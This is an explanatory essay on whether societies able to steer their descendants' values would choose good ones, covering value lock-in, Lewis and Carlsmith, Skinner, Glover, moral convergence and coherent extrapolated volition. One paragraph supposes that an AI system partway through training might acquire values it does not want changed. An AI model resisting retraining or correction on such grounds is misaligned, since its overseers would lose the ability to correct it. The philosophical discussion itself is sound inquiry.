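# Would a society able to steer its own moral development choose good values?

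## What the question asks

Steering moral development means deliberately changing what a population or its descendants will value, or making their existing values permanent. Parents, teachers, priests and governments have always tried to do this, but their influence has been imprecise and seldom permanent. Philosophers and researchers who study the long-term future now ask what would happen if a society became much better at it. They worry that the first society to do so might choose values that other people find worthless or horrifying, and make them last for a very long time. The subject draws on moral philosophy, the history of states that tried to remake their citizens, surveys, psychological experiments and, recently, artificial intelligence research.

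The philosopher Regina Rini wrote in a guest post on a philosophy blog that gene editing could not program a particular moral belief. But an edit might change how strongly the brain responds to certain chemical signals, and so make people quicker to trust others or less inclined to favour their own ethnic group. Suppose that in a country where gene editing has become an ordinary part of having children, parliament pays for both edits, hoping for citizens who trust more and discriminate less.

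A school can also teach tolerance, but the child may hear otherwise at home and can argue with the lesson, whereas the edit changes the disposition that the child brings to every such lesson. A school also has to teach each new year's pupils afresh, while heritable edits pass to grandchildren without any further decision.

It is less certain how much stronger the new methods would be, and whether their effects would be permanent. In the comments under her post, Rini wrote that teaching has comparatively small effects, which people have already accepted, and that she suspected the new methods would work better, though she offered no evidence for this. A reader replied that universal education and telecommunications had already changed moral life massively, and that people who can engineer a trait can also engineer it away. But people will undo an edit only if they want to, and an edit that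 changes what they want could remove that desire.

Rini's case is also mild. The philosopher William MacAskill describes a much more extreme one in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay for Forethought, a research organisation concerned with the transition to advanced AI. He imagines designers who choose the next generation's preferences outright. He expects most of the beings they design to be AI systems, but thinks they will probably design biological children too once the technology allows.

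### Steering, drift, path dependence and lock-in

A society's values include what it considers good or bad, who it thinks matters morally, and which of these it puts first. In *Axiological Futurism*, John Danaher sorts changes in values by whether a society widens or narrows the circle of beings it cares about, adds or drops a good, or reorders its priorities. These changes can happen in several ways.

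Steering can fail to leave much behind. The Egyptian pharaoh Akhenaten stopped the worship of every god but Aten and built monuments with names like "Sturdy are the Monuments of the Sun Disc Forever". Traditional worship gradually returned after his death and many of the monuments came down, as Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022), in *AGI and Lock-in*, recount. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is their term for AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person.)

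Moral drift is change in a society's values that nobody chose and that may not be an improvement. Rini mentions attitudes to sampling and remixing other people's work, which already seem to differ between generations because of technology only a few decades old. Nobody planned that difference, and the next technology may erase it.

Path dependence is the lasting influence of early events on later outcomes, and it can occur without any change in values. For example, VHS beat Betamax as the format for home video partly because of a small early lead, which rental shops amplified by stocking the more popular tapes. VHS then remained the standard until discs replaced tape.

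Value lock-in is the extreme case of path dependence, in which one set of values shapes a society for a very long time and hardly anything can dislodge it. It can happen without steering or drift. Finnveden and colleagues describe a world in which people no longer age, no major technology remains to be invented, and AI systems reliably pursue whatever goals their makers give them. Values in such a world might settle by default, without anyone intending it.

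Writers define lock-in differently, and the definition affects what counts as a danger. The EA Forum's *Value lock-in*, a short reference entry, describes a state in which the values that determine the long-term future "can no longer be altered". That wording leaves out a ruler who could change course at any time and never does, which MacAskill regards as one of the central cases. Finnveden and colleagues instead define lock-in as an event after which all powerful actors hold values from a much smaller set than they might have held before, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside that set. Because this definition is based on probability, it covers both values that nobody can change and values that nobody in power will change.

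Its inventors admit that it does not distinguish a rash decision to make one person's current best guess permanent from the settled outlook of a society that has reflected for a long time and would still listen to a new argument. Most people would fear the rash decision far more.

### Four claims inside the worry

The worry combines four claims: some group will gain the power to steer a society's moral development, that group might not have good values, it will use the power to promote the values it has, and the result will last. A person can accept some of these claims and reject others.

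The claim that some group will gain this power is partly a forecast about technology, and the group need not be a clique. The writer C. S. Lewis imagined a few hundred "conditioners" deciding what everyone after them would value. In an essay on Lewis, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that even a democratic, worldwide process, if it took place within one or a few generations, would involve very few people compared with the number living under its results. Rini expects a less democratic process, with the tools controlled by those who benefit from existing power structures.

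Being good at steering its moral development does not make a society's values good. A country might lead the world in genetics or computing and still share the moral outlook of its time, including its blind spots. There are also reasons to expect its values to be worse than average. MacAskill argues that people who become dictators are more likely than others to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic. In *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, Althaus fears that malevolence and ideological fanaticism would keep some people's values incompatible with an excellent future even after long reflection. Even decent people might not choose good values, because they may be rightly confident about a few moral questions, but Rini thinks it would be unreasonable for them to be that confident about all of them.

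A group able to steer its own values might choose not to, or might use that power only to keep debate open. MacAskill thinks it fairly likely that some people would try to exert control once they could, because rulers have so often tried to entrench themselves and because holding on to power helps to protect whatever one values. People may also seek control out of conscience, since leaving the future open means accepting some risk that fascists will one day run it. Rini gives a benevolent argument for control. If people today can make later generations more caring, it seems obvious that they should, especially when those generations will have to finish projects such as ending racism. But Finnveden and colleagues allow that almost nobody might want an institution whose goals its founders could not later change. Much seems to depend on whether the group mainly fears its own mistakes, which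 is a reason to keep its decisions reversible, or its opponents, which is a reason to make them permanent.

Values have kept changing for most of history, which is evidence against the claim that the result will last. MacAskill answers by comparing history to a roulette wheel, which is wildly unpredictable while it spins and then comes to rest. The comparison shows only that past change does not guarantee future change. His argument that values will stop changing relies instead on technologies that would remove old obstacles to lasting values, such as the deaths of rulers.

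The worry depends on all four claims, so moderate confidence in each leaves considerable doubt about the whole. If the claim about values means that the group's values will in fact be bad, someone who gives each claim a 70 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole worry about 24 per cent (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The numbers are invented, and the claims are related in practice, since a ruthless person is probably more likely both to seize the power and to use it. Still, a 24 per cent chance would be high for a mistake that might never be corrected.

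It also matters which claim is false. If only the claim about duration is false, the outcome resembles Akhenaten's rule of Egypt, which may have been bad to live through but ended. If only the claim about bad values is false, lock-in might be welcome. Finnveden and colleagues suggest, for example, that people might want to secure some basic human rights for a very long time.

### Whose verdict "worthless or horrifying" reports

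Roughly, values are worthless if they leave out what is worth having, and horrifying if they favour something repellent. Both words express a judgement that somebody has to make.

Danaher, drawing on the philosopher Owen Flanagan, contrasts Buddhist moral communities, which usually deny or play down the value of righteous anger, with Western liberal communities, which embrace it. A Buddhist society could, hypothetically, remove the capacity for righteous anger from all its descendants.

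People alive now would probably disagree about whether this was a loss. Their opinion matters to some extent, because they must decide whether to permit such things. But a set of values is not bad just because it differs from present opinion. By that standard, a slave-owning society would have been right to fear abolition. Danaher observes that earlier generations held beliefs now considered bigoted, and that they would probably have found many of today's beliefs abhorrent.

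A rival society might judge more harshly. Liberal neighbours could think the Buddhist society had lost the ability to protest against injustice, while the Buddhist society could think its neighbours' furious grandchildren were suffering pointlessly. Each verdict would accurately reflect the values of the society that gave it, but neither would help an outsider who didn't already side with one of them.

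The neighbours might also ask what they would think if they knew more. If they learned how people without anger live, and whether injustice spreads among them, they might drop their objection or hold it more firmly. The judge is then a better-informed version of the neighbours, whose verdict can differ from the one they would give today.

Finally, there may be a moral truth that does not depend on any of these judges. If so, present people, rival societies and even their better-informed selves could all be wrong about whether the loss of righteous anger was bad.

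The descendants themselves could also judge, but the steering may have shaped their verdict. MacAskill thinks that the subjects of a future dictatorship would probably endorse it, because their rulers would have designed them to. Rini predicts instead that later people will notice the influence and may rightly resent it. But they can resent it only if the steering left them able to. Contentment among steered people is therefore weak evidence that the steering went well, while resentment would be somewhat better evidence that it went badly.

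### What "good values" could mean

Rini argues that nobody can settle what to do about these technologies without taking a view on what morality is, a metaethical question that philosophers usually treat separately from practical ethics. She seems right at least about the present question, because the meaning of "Would the society choose good values?" depends on one's metaethical view.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005), moral realists hold that moral claims are attempts to state facts and that at least some of them are true. Some realists add that these facts do not depend on human thought and practice. The stronger version matters here because only under it could everyone be wrong about morality. Good values would then be the ones that fit the moral facts, and slavery would be wrong even if every living person approved of it. A society that steers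 its descendants' values could be mistaken about them, much as it can be mistaken about medicine.

Moral realism could be true without anyone being able to find the moral facts. Carlsmith considers this the strongest objection to realism, though he notes that a similar difficulty arises for mathematics. He doubts realism but does not dismiss it, and he wants humanity to end up able to notice if it is true. A society could lose that ability by locking in its values early. Danaher adds that even if moral truth is timeless, people's values would still change, because their awareness of that truth and their attitudes towards it would keep changing.

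Subjectivism is the view that what is good depends on the attitudes of the person or group judging. On the simplest version, good values are whatever the judge approves of. A society that steers its moral development and approves of the result can then truthfully call its values good, even while its horrified neighbours truthfully deny it. The remaining worries are conflict between them and ordinary mistakes about how to get what one wants. Subjectivism also makes moral progress harder to describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether people can make sense of progress or backsliding without some authoritative standard, and the same doubt applies to drift. A subjectivist can say that a society drifted away from values she holds, but she has no neutral standpoint from which to call that a decline.

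Many subjectivists therefore appeal to idealised values. They count as good the values that a person or society would endorse after learning more and reflecting well. On this view, a society that steers its moral development can make a serious mistake even if there is no independent moral truth. Parliament might edit the nation's children to be more trusting and make the change permanent, when its own members would have rejected it after another century of thought. But the view needs a standard for reflecting well, and different standards may lead the same people to different values.

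Some philosophers reject both realism and subjectivism. Non-cognitivists think that people use moral claims to express emotions or take a stand, not to report facts. Error theorists think that moral claims are meant to report facts but never succeed. An error theorist has to say that, strictly speaking, no society could choose good values. She can still ask whether a society would come to regret its choice, and whether it could still reverse it by then.

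## The argument that shaping later generations' values means ruling over them

Even if a society chose values that its descendants never regretted, a few people would have made that choice for everyone else. The best-known objection to this comes from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man* (1944). In the last of its three lectures, Lewis argues that people who can decide what later generations will value thereby rule over them, and that this rule is tyranny unless an objective morality binds both the rulers and the ruled.

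### The argument in four steps

Lewis asks who holds the power in "man's conquest of nature". Anyone with the money can use an aeroplane, a radio or a contraceptive, but the people who make, own or license these things can withhold them. People are also targets of aeroplanes, which drop bombs, and radios, which carry propaganda. Contraception lets the living decide who will be born and, if they use it for selective breeding, what those people will be like. Lewis concludes that power over nature is really the power of some people over others. He thinks this would be true even if the powerful behaved better, and that public ownership would only pass the power to majorities and governments.

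This first step is too quick because, as Carlsmith argues in his 2024 essay on Lewis, selling people a service is very different from coercing them. An airline passenger gains an option and may refuse it, so total power can grow without anyone losing any. But Carlsmith accepts the only claim the rest of the argument needs, which is that new tools often give some people new ways to dominate others.

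The second step begins with the observation that each generation shapes the next but also rejects part of what it inherited, so every generation's influence weakens over time. Lewis then supposes that one age, perhaps the thirtieth century, learns through breeding and a perfected psychology to make its descendants whatever it likes. That age would probably have broken with its own ancestors, so it would escape their influence while fixing the values of everyone after it. Its descendants might own marvellous machines, but that age would already have decided how they would use them. The third step is that even within that age a small minority would make the decisions, so a few hundred people would rule over billions.

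The fourth step concerns how these "conditioners" would choose. Earlier educators had little power to carry out their plans. John Locke wanted children to have leaky shoes and no inclination for poetry, and Lewis is grateful that mothers, nurses and children themselves got in the way of such plans. Those educators also believed they were bound by the morality they taught. Lewis calls that morality the Tao, after the Chinese word for "the Way", and believes that Greek, Hindu, Jewish, Christian and Chinese traditions all recognise it as something true that nobody invented.

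Lewis's conditioners have explained the Tao away. They regard conscience as the product of causes that they now control, and they have to decide whether later people should go on having a sense of duty. They can't base that decision on duty, because they are deciding whether to preserve it. They can't appeal to the survival of the species either, since they must also decide whether people will go on caring about posterity. Once they have discarded all claims about what is right, they still have their wants, which can't be discredited in the same way because they never depended on such claims. So they follow whichever impulse is strongest, and their impulses come from heredity, digestion and the weather. Some of these impulses might be kind, but only by luck. Humanity's conquest of nature would leave it ruled by the natural impulses of a few people. Lewis thinks that only belief in an objective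 morality allows "a rule which is not tyranny or an obedience which is not slavery".

### The Roman father

Lewis illustrates the difference between old and new education with a Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and seemly to die for one's country. The father believes this and is giving the boy the best he has. A modern teacher might think such sayings only express feelings, but still want young men to be willing to die because the survivors benefit. He could produce this feeling in the boy without sharing it. Lewis says the father initiates his son, as grown birds teach young ones to fly, while the teacher conditions the boy, as a poultry-keeper raises birds for purposes they know nothing about.

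Both boys could hear identical words and die in the same battle, but the father is sincere, whereas the teacher is using his pupil. That difference matters, but sincerity does little to protect children, since a loving father could sincerely teach his son that their nation should enslave its neighbours. Lewis can answer that extreme nationalism takes one piece of traditional morality, the duty to one's own people, and separates it from the justice that should limit it. But then the father's right to teach depends on whether he has understood the Tao correctly. His son cannot check this, and neither can critics outside the tradition, since Lewis holds that only people who understand its spirit from within can tell which changes to it are legitimate.

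Carlsmith argues that if there is no Tao, the Roman father chooses his son's values according to his own preferences, as the conditioners do, but with less power. Every parent and teacher does the same. If Lewis's reasoning condemns all of them, he probably counts too many kinds of influence as tyranny. Carlsmith adds that the unpleasantness of this conclusion is not evidence for moral realism. If rule without an objective morality is tyranny, there might simply be a lot of tyranny, and rulers who falsely believed in their authority would be harder to correct.

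### Whether the conditioners would have only impulse to go on

Lewis assumes that people will lose their moral commitments once they can explain and alter them. Carlsmith sees no reason why they should. Someone able to make herself love cruelty instead of joy can decide not to, because the change would lead her to create a crueller world. Lewis would object that she is relying on her love of joy to justify keeping it. Carlsmith replies that, strictly, she is relying on what she loves now to choose between things she might love in future. He compares her to a person who could make the word "dog" mean cat from tomorrow, but who can still talk sensibly about dogs today.

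A direct reply to Lewis, Gregory Jordan's *The Invention of Man* (2008), attacks the same assumption from another side. Jordan argues that people's existing motives determine how strongly each impulse weighs with them, so a person choosing between impulses is not standing outside all values. He considers a man who likes chocolate and could delete the liking. The man need not obey the craving of the moment. He can find out why he likes chocolate, what part it has played in his life and what his eating it does to others, and then decide in the light of everything he cares about. Jordan thinks that self-knowledge of this sort can guide people who alter their own motives. He does not think the Tao can, because Lewis gives no evidence for it and cultures differ as well as agree. (Whether careful reflection would remove those differences is a separate question.)

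This is a good reply to the claim that only whim would remain, but self-knowledge makes decisions coherent without making them good. A cruel man who understood himself perfectly might decide to become better at cruelty. Jordan hopes that people will care less about dominating one another once they learn from science that the desire is left over from ancient competition for rank, though he allows that this may be too optimistic. The man with the chocolate is also changing only himself. Jordan deliberately leaves aside the harder part of Lewis's problem, the elite who change everyone else.

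### Creating people and altering them

Carlsmith thinks that Lewis confuses two ways of influencing what people value. Suppose Alice would care only about making paperclips, while Bob would love joy and beauty and be glad to be alive. If neither exists yet, creating Bob overrides nobody's wishes about their own values, but rewiring Alice's brain in her sleep to make her like Bob, once she exists, would override hers. Decisions that affect distant generations mostly resemble creating Bob, because they change which people come to exist, a point Carlsmith takes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. So most steering of the distant future would lack the obvious victim that the word "tyranny" suggests.

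The line between creating someone and altering someone who already exists is not sharp. When the parliament in Rini's example pays for gene edits, people could argue about whether an edited embryo becomes a different child or the same child altered. The answer hardly matters here, because an embryo has no wishes for the edit to override. The moral question seems to depend on whether a will already exists, and a will can develop while the shaping is still going on. Carlsmith raises this possibility about artificial intelligence. Training repeatedly adjusts an existing system, even if developers say they are creating one with good values from scratch. Partway through, the system might acquire values that it does not want changed. If the system also matters morally, further training could resemble what the intruder did to Alice.

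Creating contented people does not make everything permissible either. Carlsmith imagines a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. The philosopher Jonathan Glover, in *What Sort of People Should There Be?* (1984), describes a slave species that combines the docility of farm animals with some human skills. Glover expects people to object that, even if genetic engineers removed all the slaves' frustration, their lives would lack possibilities that a fully human life has.

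He also notes that that objection depends heavily on what these creatures are compared with. If farmers bred them in place of ordinary cows, and the number of humans stayed the same, one could call them improved cows, and it is hard to see how the world would be worse. So a critic who condemns the creation of contented people usually has to claim that some lives are better than others.

### Freedom under a maker's influence

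Suppose Bob's creator also gives him a machine that can produce either joy or paperclips, knowing that he will choose joy. Lewis would say that the creator has already made Bob's choice. Carlsmith says Bob is as free as anyone. He can think for as long as he likes, nobody threatens him, and he chooses joy because he loves it more. All choices have causes, and Carlsmith does not see why it should matter that one of the causes was a person. He asks readers to imagine learning that a powerful being created them to pursue the goals they now have. They could still quit their jobs as easily as before. His position is a version of compatibilism, the view that a choice can be both caused and free.

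Some people reject compatibilism and think that no fully caused choice is free. On their view, people whom nobody designed are also unfree, so the conditioners are not to blame for the next generation's lack of freedom. Lewis's claim that one generation's power takes freedom from the next looks weak whether or not compatibilism is true.

But a person can have free will and still have a master. Glover's contented slave could also think for as long as he was able, face no threats and serve because he preferred serving. Whether anyone dominates him depends on other things, such as who gains from his preferences and whether he could ever question them. Carlsmith's argument about freedom does not settle whether he is dominated, and Carlsmith accepts that people can be tyrants over those they create.

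### Telling argument from conditioning

If there are no moral facts, it is hard to say how convincing someone differs from reprogramming them. Carlsmith considers this a serious difficulty for people who reject moral realism. They could limit themselves to showing others what follows from the values those others already hold. But then, if Alice values paperclips, they could help her make more and never try to persuade her to care about happiness instead.

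Carlsmith's partial answer is to look at how the influence works. It matters whether people agreed to the conversation, understood what it might do to them and could have walked away. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but very unhappy at the idea of them doing it by adjusting his neurons, although both would affect his brain. Moral realists need these distinctions too, since a Christian can be sure of her faith without approving of an inquisition.

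Young children do not fit these tests. A toddler cannot give informed consent to lessons in sharing. Carlsmith wonders how parents could know whether their child is secretly a follower of Ayn Rand, the novelist who praised selfishness, and would despise the lessons on reflection. He suspects that there is often no answer, because the child's values have not yet formed. A baby's wishes mostly concern food, play and its mother, and an adult mind extrapolated only from those might be grotesque, so parents have to do some of the shaping. He admits he would not like other beings to reason this way about him. He also thinks that adults remain partly unformed, and that friends, lovers and works of art continue to shape them.

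Parents can at least leave a child able to reconsider the values they teach. A child who learns to share can later read Ayn Rand, meet selfish people who prosper, and change her mind. A drug that made selfishness unthinkable would prevent that. Children keep this ability only to a degree, since every upbringing makes some later thoughts harder to have. Wanting to preserve it is itself one of the parents' values, but a subjectivist can hold that value without believing in moral facts. Most families differ in this respect from Lewis's conditioners, who would decide whether their subjects could ever reconsider.

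### Skinner on controlling the controllers

In *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), the psychologist B. F. Skinner defended much of what Lewis feared. Skinner studied how consequences shape behaviour. People and animals tend to repeat actions that bring rewards or end something unpleasant, and he believed that such control is everywhere. A blog post, *Question of Control* (2012), quotes him as writing, "We can only change the controlling conditions". On this view, the Roman father was conditioning his son whatever he believed he was doing, and a society does better to design its methods openly, with fewer punishments and more rewards.

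Skinner thought that rewards could be harmful too. He argued that people fight a master with a whip but seldom resist pleasant inducements that harm them later. He mentioned prisoners who volunteer for dangerous drug experiments in return for shorter sentences, and asked whether they are really free when the state imposed those sentences.

Skinner also addressed what would happen if the controllers used their power badly. According to The Harvard Crimson's review of *Beyond Freedom and Dignity* (1971), he answered that the people under control would revolt and place controls on the controllers. The threat of revolt may restrain an ordinary government, whose subjects can defect, strike or vote it out, but it would not restrain people who could decide what their subjects wanted.

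Skinner comes close to conceding this. He thinks the real threat is a system of slavery so well designed that nobody rebels. He quotes Rousseau's advice to teachers that a pupil should do only what he wants, but want only what the teacher wants him to do. Rousseau trusted teachers to be benevolent, but Skinner replies that benevolence is no guarantee against the misuse of power.

In a later passage from *Reflections on Behaviorism and Society*, which the B. F. Skinner Foundation quotes, Skinner says that revolt and counter-control lead at best to an "uneasy equilibrium". He proposes going further and designing a culture that looks beyond the immediate interests of both sides. But somebody has to design that culture, and the designers need an aim. Skinner's was the culture's survival. Noam Chomsky asked in The New York Review of Books what objection could remain to strict controls that served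 this aim, if freedom and dignity were relics. Lewis had already asked why people who had given up duty should care whether anything survived.

### Spreading the choice among parents

Glover is more willing than Lewis to change human nature. He points out that if average intelligence were naturally fifteen points higher, nobody would think it should be lowered, so the objection to raising it cannot be that the present level is best. He thinks the most plausible worry behind complaints about "playing God" is that any small group has a limited outlook, which might come to limit human variety.

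One remedy is to let parents choose instead of a central group. Glover discusses the philosopher Robert Nozick's "genetic supermarket", in which parents order their children's traits and nobody plans the overall result. This would address Lewis's complaint that a few hundred people choose for everyone, but not his complaint that earlier generations rule later ones, since the children would have no more say than before. Parents would also need limits. Glover imagines a sect whose members want children unable to read, so that nothing can corrupt their faith. If enough parents chose competitive children, others might feel forced to follow, until most people lived in a society they had not wanted. Preventing this would require rules and some central authority, though that authority would have much less to decide.

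Even careful planners could go wrong. In another of Glover's examples, they set out to produce imaginative, creative people and discover too late that these people are also violent. When the planners propose to correct the next generation, the violent people refuse because they like themselves as they are. Glover still thinks some genetic improvement could be acceptable, provided that there are strong reasons to think the risk of disaster is very small and that the benefits are large enough to justify that risk.

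### When the chosen values are good

Suppose the planners make no mistake, and their descendants turn out honest and kind. Carlsmith guesses that Lewis would still call the planners tyrants if they had promoted honesty and kindness merely because they preferred those traits. This is hard to accept, because the descendants would live the same lives whatever theory of ethics the planners held.

The method used to shape values gives better grounds for complaint. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi who is about to kill five children. A bystander can stop him only with a dart that will permanently make him kind. Carlsmith thinks she may use it because the man is about to commit murder, much as she might otherwise have shot him. Bad values alone would not justify the dart, so she should not fire one at a neighbour who peacefully stacks paperclips in their own yard. Changing an existing person's values against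 their will can therefore be wrong even if the new values would be better.

People who do not exist yet cannot have that complaint, and leaving their values alone is not clearly more innocent. If one group declines to influence those values, other people will, or chance and natural selection will. Carlsmith grants that chance cannot dominate anyone, which is a real advantage over a dictator. But he does not think the results of chance are better in principle, since nature has also produced smallpox and dementia.

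### What is left of Lewis's case

If moral realism is false, Lewis loses his claim that only belief in an objective morality can prevent tyranny, but his points about power do not depend on realism. A few people would still have decided for a great many others who could not object. A living ruler can receive a petition or fear a rebellion, but dead conditioners cannot. They also cannot exploit anyone, so "slavery" is the wrong word for the condition of descendants who are healthy, unthreatened and glad to exist. The better complaint is that the conditioners are unaccountable, and a subjectivist who values accountability can make it as sincerely as Lewis could.

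Lewis feared that the conditioners would rule for their own pleasure. Conditioners who mean well would not do that, but they could still be mistaken. Kindness adds to this danger in one way, because kind people may want to spare their descendants the discontent that often makes people question how their elders raised them. The conditioners could guard against this by leaving later generations able to notice and undo mistakes. But the more of that ability they left, the less they would be conditioners in Lewis's sense.

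## Whether careful reflection would bring different societies to the same values

Well-meaning conditioners could still be mistaken, but careful reflection might correct their mistakes. If reflection would also lead every society to the same values, it would matter much less which society first learned to steer its moral development. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill report that a surprising number of people who read their drafts thought even a global dictator would, in good conditions, have a good chance of working out what makes the future valuable and bringing it about.

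### The case for expecting agreement

Many moral disagreements are partly disagreements about facts. Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect different consequences, and better evidence could settle that. Other disagreements come from mistakes in reasoning that people would admit once someone pointed them out. If most disagreement had these two sources, societies that corrected their mistakes would tend to end up with the same values.

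Derek Parfit claimed in *On What Matters* (2011) that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they knew all the relevant facts, used the same concepts, thought carefully about the arguments and were free of distorting influences. His moral realism depended partly on this claim, because if people would still disagree deeply in those conditions, it would be hard to believe that they can recognise moral truths at all.

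Parfit also argued that rival moral theories agree more than their defenders suppose. Kantians look for principles that everyone could rationally want everyone to accept, contractualists for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and rule consequentialists for rules that would have the best results if everyone accepted them. Parfit thought that the best versions of all three theories would tell people to do the same things. *Underdetermination in Normative Ethics* instead treats his argument as a sign that several moral theories can fit the same verdicts while explaining them differently.

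A society deciding what to do could ignore the theories' different explanations if the theories agreed about every possible case. If they agree only about familiar cases, the explanations will matter when a new case comes up, such as whether to create a mind that enjoys servitude. Parfit's argument also concerns the versions of the theories he thought best, and a society might start from a theory he left out or from no theory at all.

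### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) tried to turn what better-informed people would want into a goal for a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. He did not want its programmers to impose their own morality on everyone else or make their mistakes permanent.

Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his "volition" is for box B, because he would ask for that box if he knew where the diamond was.

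The superintelligence would extend this idea to all of humanity. It would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had spent longer growing up together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is protecting others, when his real motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his decision if he hated Steve less. The superintelligence would conclude that Fred's volition does not include killing Steve.

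The AI would then look for strong agreement among these predicted wishes. A strong, clear wish held by 10 per cent of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60 per cent. The AI would give less weight to wishes that were hard to predict or hard to explain to people as they are now. It would need much less agreement to prevent something than to make something happen. Yudkowsky imagines that people's distant future selves would probably value cheesecake hugely, for reasons nobody alive could understand. The AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake on that basis, but it might stop people from destroying the cheesecakes they have.

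Yudkowsky meant this procedure only as a starting point. It would first work out what procedure humanity would prefer, and that procedure might then replace it. While writing the essay, he began to doubt whether his rules for weighing agreement belonged in the first version, because they could make that version too hard to replace.

The proposal depends on convergence less than its name suggests. Yudkowsky thinks it quite unlikely that there is one grand moral theory for everyone to find. Where people's predicted wishes differed, the AI would leave options open, and if humanity's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would shut down safely. But the less people's wishes agreed, the less the AI could do. The procedure is also meant to draw on the wishes of all of humanity, and a society that ran it only on its own citizens might get a different answer from its neighbours.

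A government could also claim to know what its citizens would want on reflection and use that claim to overrule them. Yudkowsky warns that people are bad at predicting what others would want and too fond of interfering for others' good. He thinks that if someone has heard the argument and still disagrees, nobody should believe a politician who claims to be doing what that person would want.

### Why present agreement is weak evidence

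Moorhouse and MacAskill argue against expecting widespread, accurate and motivating convergence, in which most people with power come to understand what makes the future good and want to bring it about. They argue this even for a future where no disaster or early lock-in prevents it.

Convergence in their sense requires an unusual motive, one that would lead people to change course if they learned that something else was better. Alice might lack this motive even if she devotes her life to fighting poverty and believes that this is the best thing to do. She might do it because she cares about the poor, and carry on even after learning that she was wrong about what was best.

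People with very different outlooks already agree that health, wealth and freedom are good, but these things help with almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters wants people to be healthy, and so does someone who thinks what matters is satisfying people's desires. Given much more powerful technology, the first might favour uniform bliss with hardly any desires, which the second might consider almost worthless. They could work together for centuries, curing diseases and ending extreme poverty, before they ran out of improvements they both wanted.

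People also conform to avoid the consequences of dissent. In the nineteenth century the Mormon Church endorsed polygamy, and the United States government pressured it intensely to stop. In 1890 the Church's president announced a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice. The two sides came to agree, but this is poor evidence that careful thought alone would have led them to agree.

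People have done very little moral reflection so far, so societies whose values are close now could still end up far apart. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to two people who set off from the same spot on courses 5 degrees apart. After walking 10 metres they are only 0.87 metres apart, but after 100 miles they are about 8.7 miles apart. Real reflection would probably change direction many times, so Moorhouse and MacAskill also model it as a random walk, in which every step goes in an unpredictable direction. The average distance between the walkers then grows with the square root of time, so walking a hundred times longer would leave them about ten times further apart, rather than a hundred times.

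Both versions of the example assume that nothing draws the walkers to the same place. If they were heading for the same town and kept checking a map, they would end up in the same place even if they set off in opposite directions. So the example shows that being close now is little reason to expect people to be close later, but it does not show that reflection drives people apart.

The spread of liberal and democratic values over the last few centuries might suggest that careful reflection would bring different societies to the same values, but there are two reasons for doubt. People shaped by modern values will naturally think that history has been moving in the right direction. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare this to a beach at sunset, where everyone sees a line of light on the water pointing straight at them, an image they borrow from the writer Douglas Hofstadter. Liberal values might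 also have spread for reasons that have little to do with their truth. For example, they might have made societies richer, an advantage that could vanish once human labour has no economic value.

Even if past changes were real improvements, they often relied on oppressed people protesting, striking and arguing for themselves. Chickens cannot do this, and neither could digital minds that someone had designed never to complain.

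### If there is a moral truth

Moorhouse and MacAskill accept that societies are more likely to converge on the same values if moral realism is true, meaning that there are moral facts that do not depend on human attitudes. But they think the truth would probably strike most people as weird, because there would be no reason for it to match what people already wanted, so people might discover what is good and not care about it.

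Philosophers disagree about whether someone can sincerely believe that stealing is wrong without being any less willing to steal. Externalists think this is possible. A society of such people could agree on the whole moral truth and still ignore it. The entry *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* on the reference site Arbital gives the example of an AI that wants only paperclips. It would keep making them whatever moral arguments it heard, and its reasoning could be free of mistakes.

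Even if internalists are right that a moral belief always brings some motivation, societies may still not reach the same values, because people who suspect that the truth would be demanding can avoid learning it. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that something similar may happen when people are reluctant to hear a lecture about their duty to give to charity.

We can only guess how strange the moral truth would be, though, and parts of it might be familiar. Some realists think that goodness is a property of certain experiences, and that having such an experience inclines a person to believe that it is good. People who tried enough experiences might then come to agree about what is good and be motivated to pursue it. Moorhouse and MacAskill see some merit in this view but are not at all confident in it. They add that the best experiences might be so alien that nobody could have them without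 ceasing to be human.

### Whether evolution could have led people to moral facts

Evolution raises a more basic problem for realists, who need to explain why human reflection would find moral facts at all. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin imagined people raised under exactly the same conditions as hive bees. Unmarried women would "think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers", and mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters. These people might all agree after careful thought, but only because they had the same kind of ancestors. The human belief that parents should care for their children might have a similar explanation.

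The philosopher Sharon Street developed this worry into a dilemma in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006). Natural selection has strongly influenced what people value, since ancestors who cared for their children left more descendants. Realists have to say whether this influence was related to the moral facts. If it was not, selection could have pushed people towards the truth only by a remarkable coincidence, and many of people's moral beliefs are probably false. Reflection would do little to correct these beliefs, because people test each one against others that selection has also influenced.

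Realists can instead say that selection favoured ancestors who could detect moral facts. Street replies that this is a scientific claim and that a simpler one explains the evidence better. Caring for children spreads a parent's genes whether or not there is a moral fact that parents ought to do it. Arbital similarly objects that if moral properties are irreducible, it is not obvious how humans could have evolved to care about them.

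The philosopher David Enoch's realist reply starts by supposing that survival is at least somewhat good. Selection pushed people towards beliefs that helped them survive, so many of those beliefs will be roughly true even though nobody's ancestors detected a moral fact. Street objects to replies like this because they assume one of the moral beliefs in question. Realists can answer that people cannot check their eyesight without using their eyes either. This seems fair as a defence of realism, but it is of limited help with convergence, since two societies could not use the goodness of survival to choose between bliss and satisfied desires.

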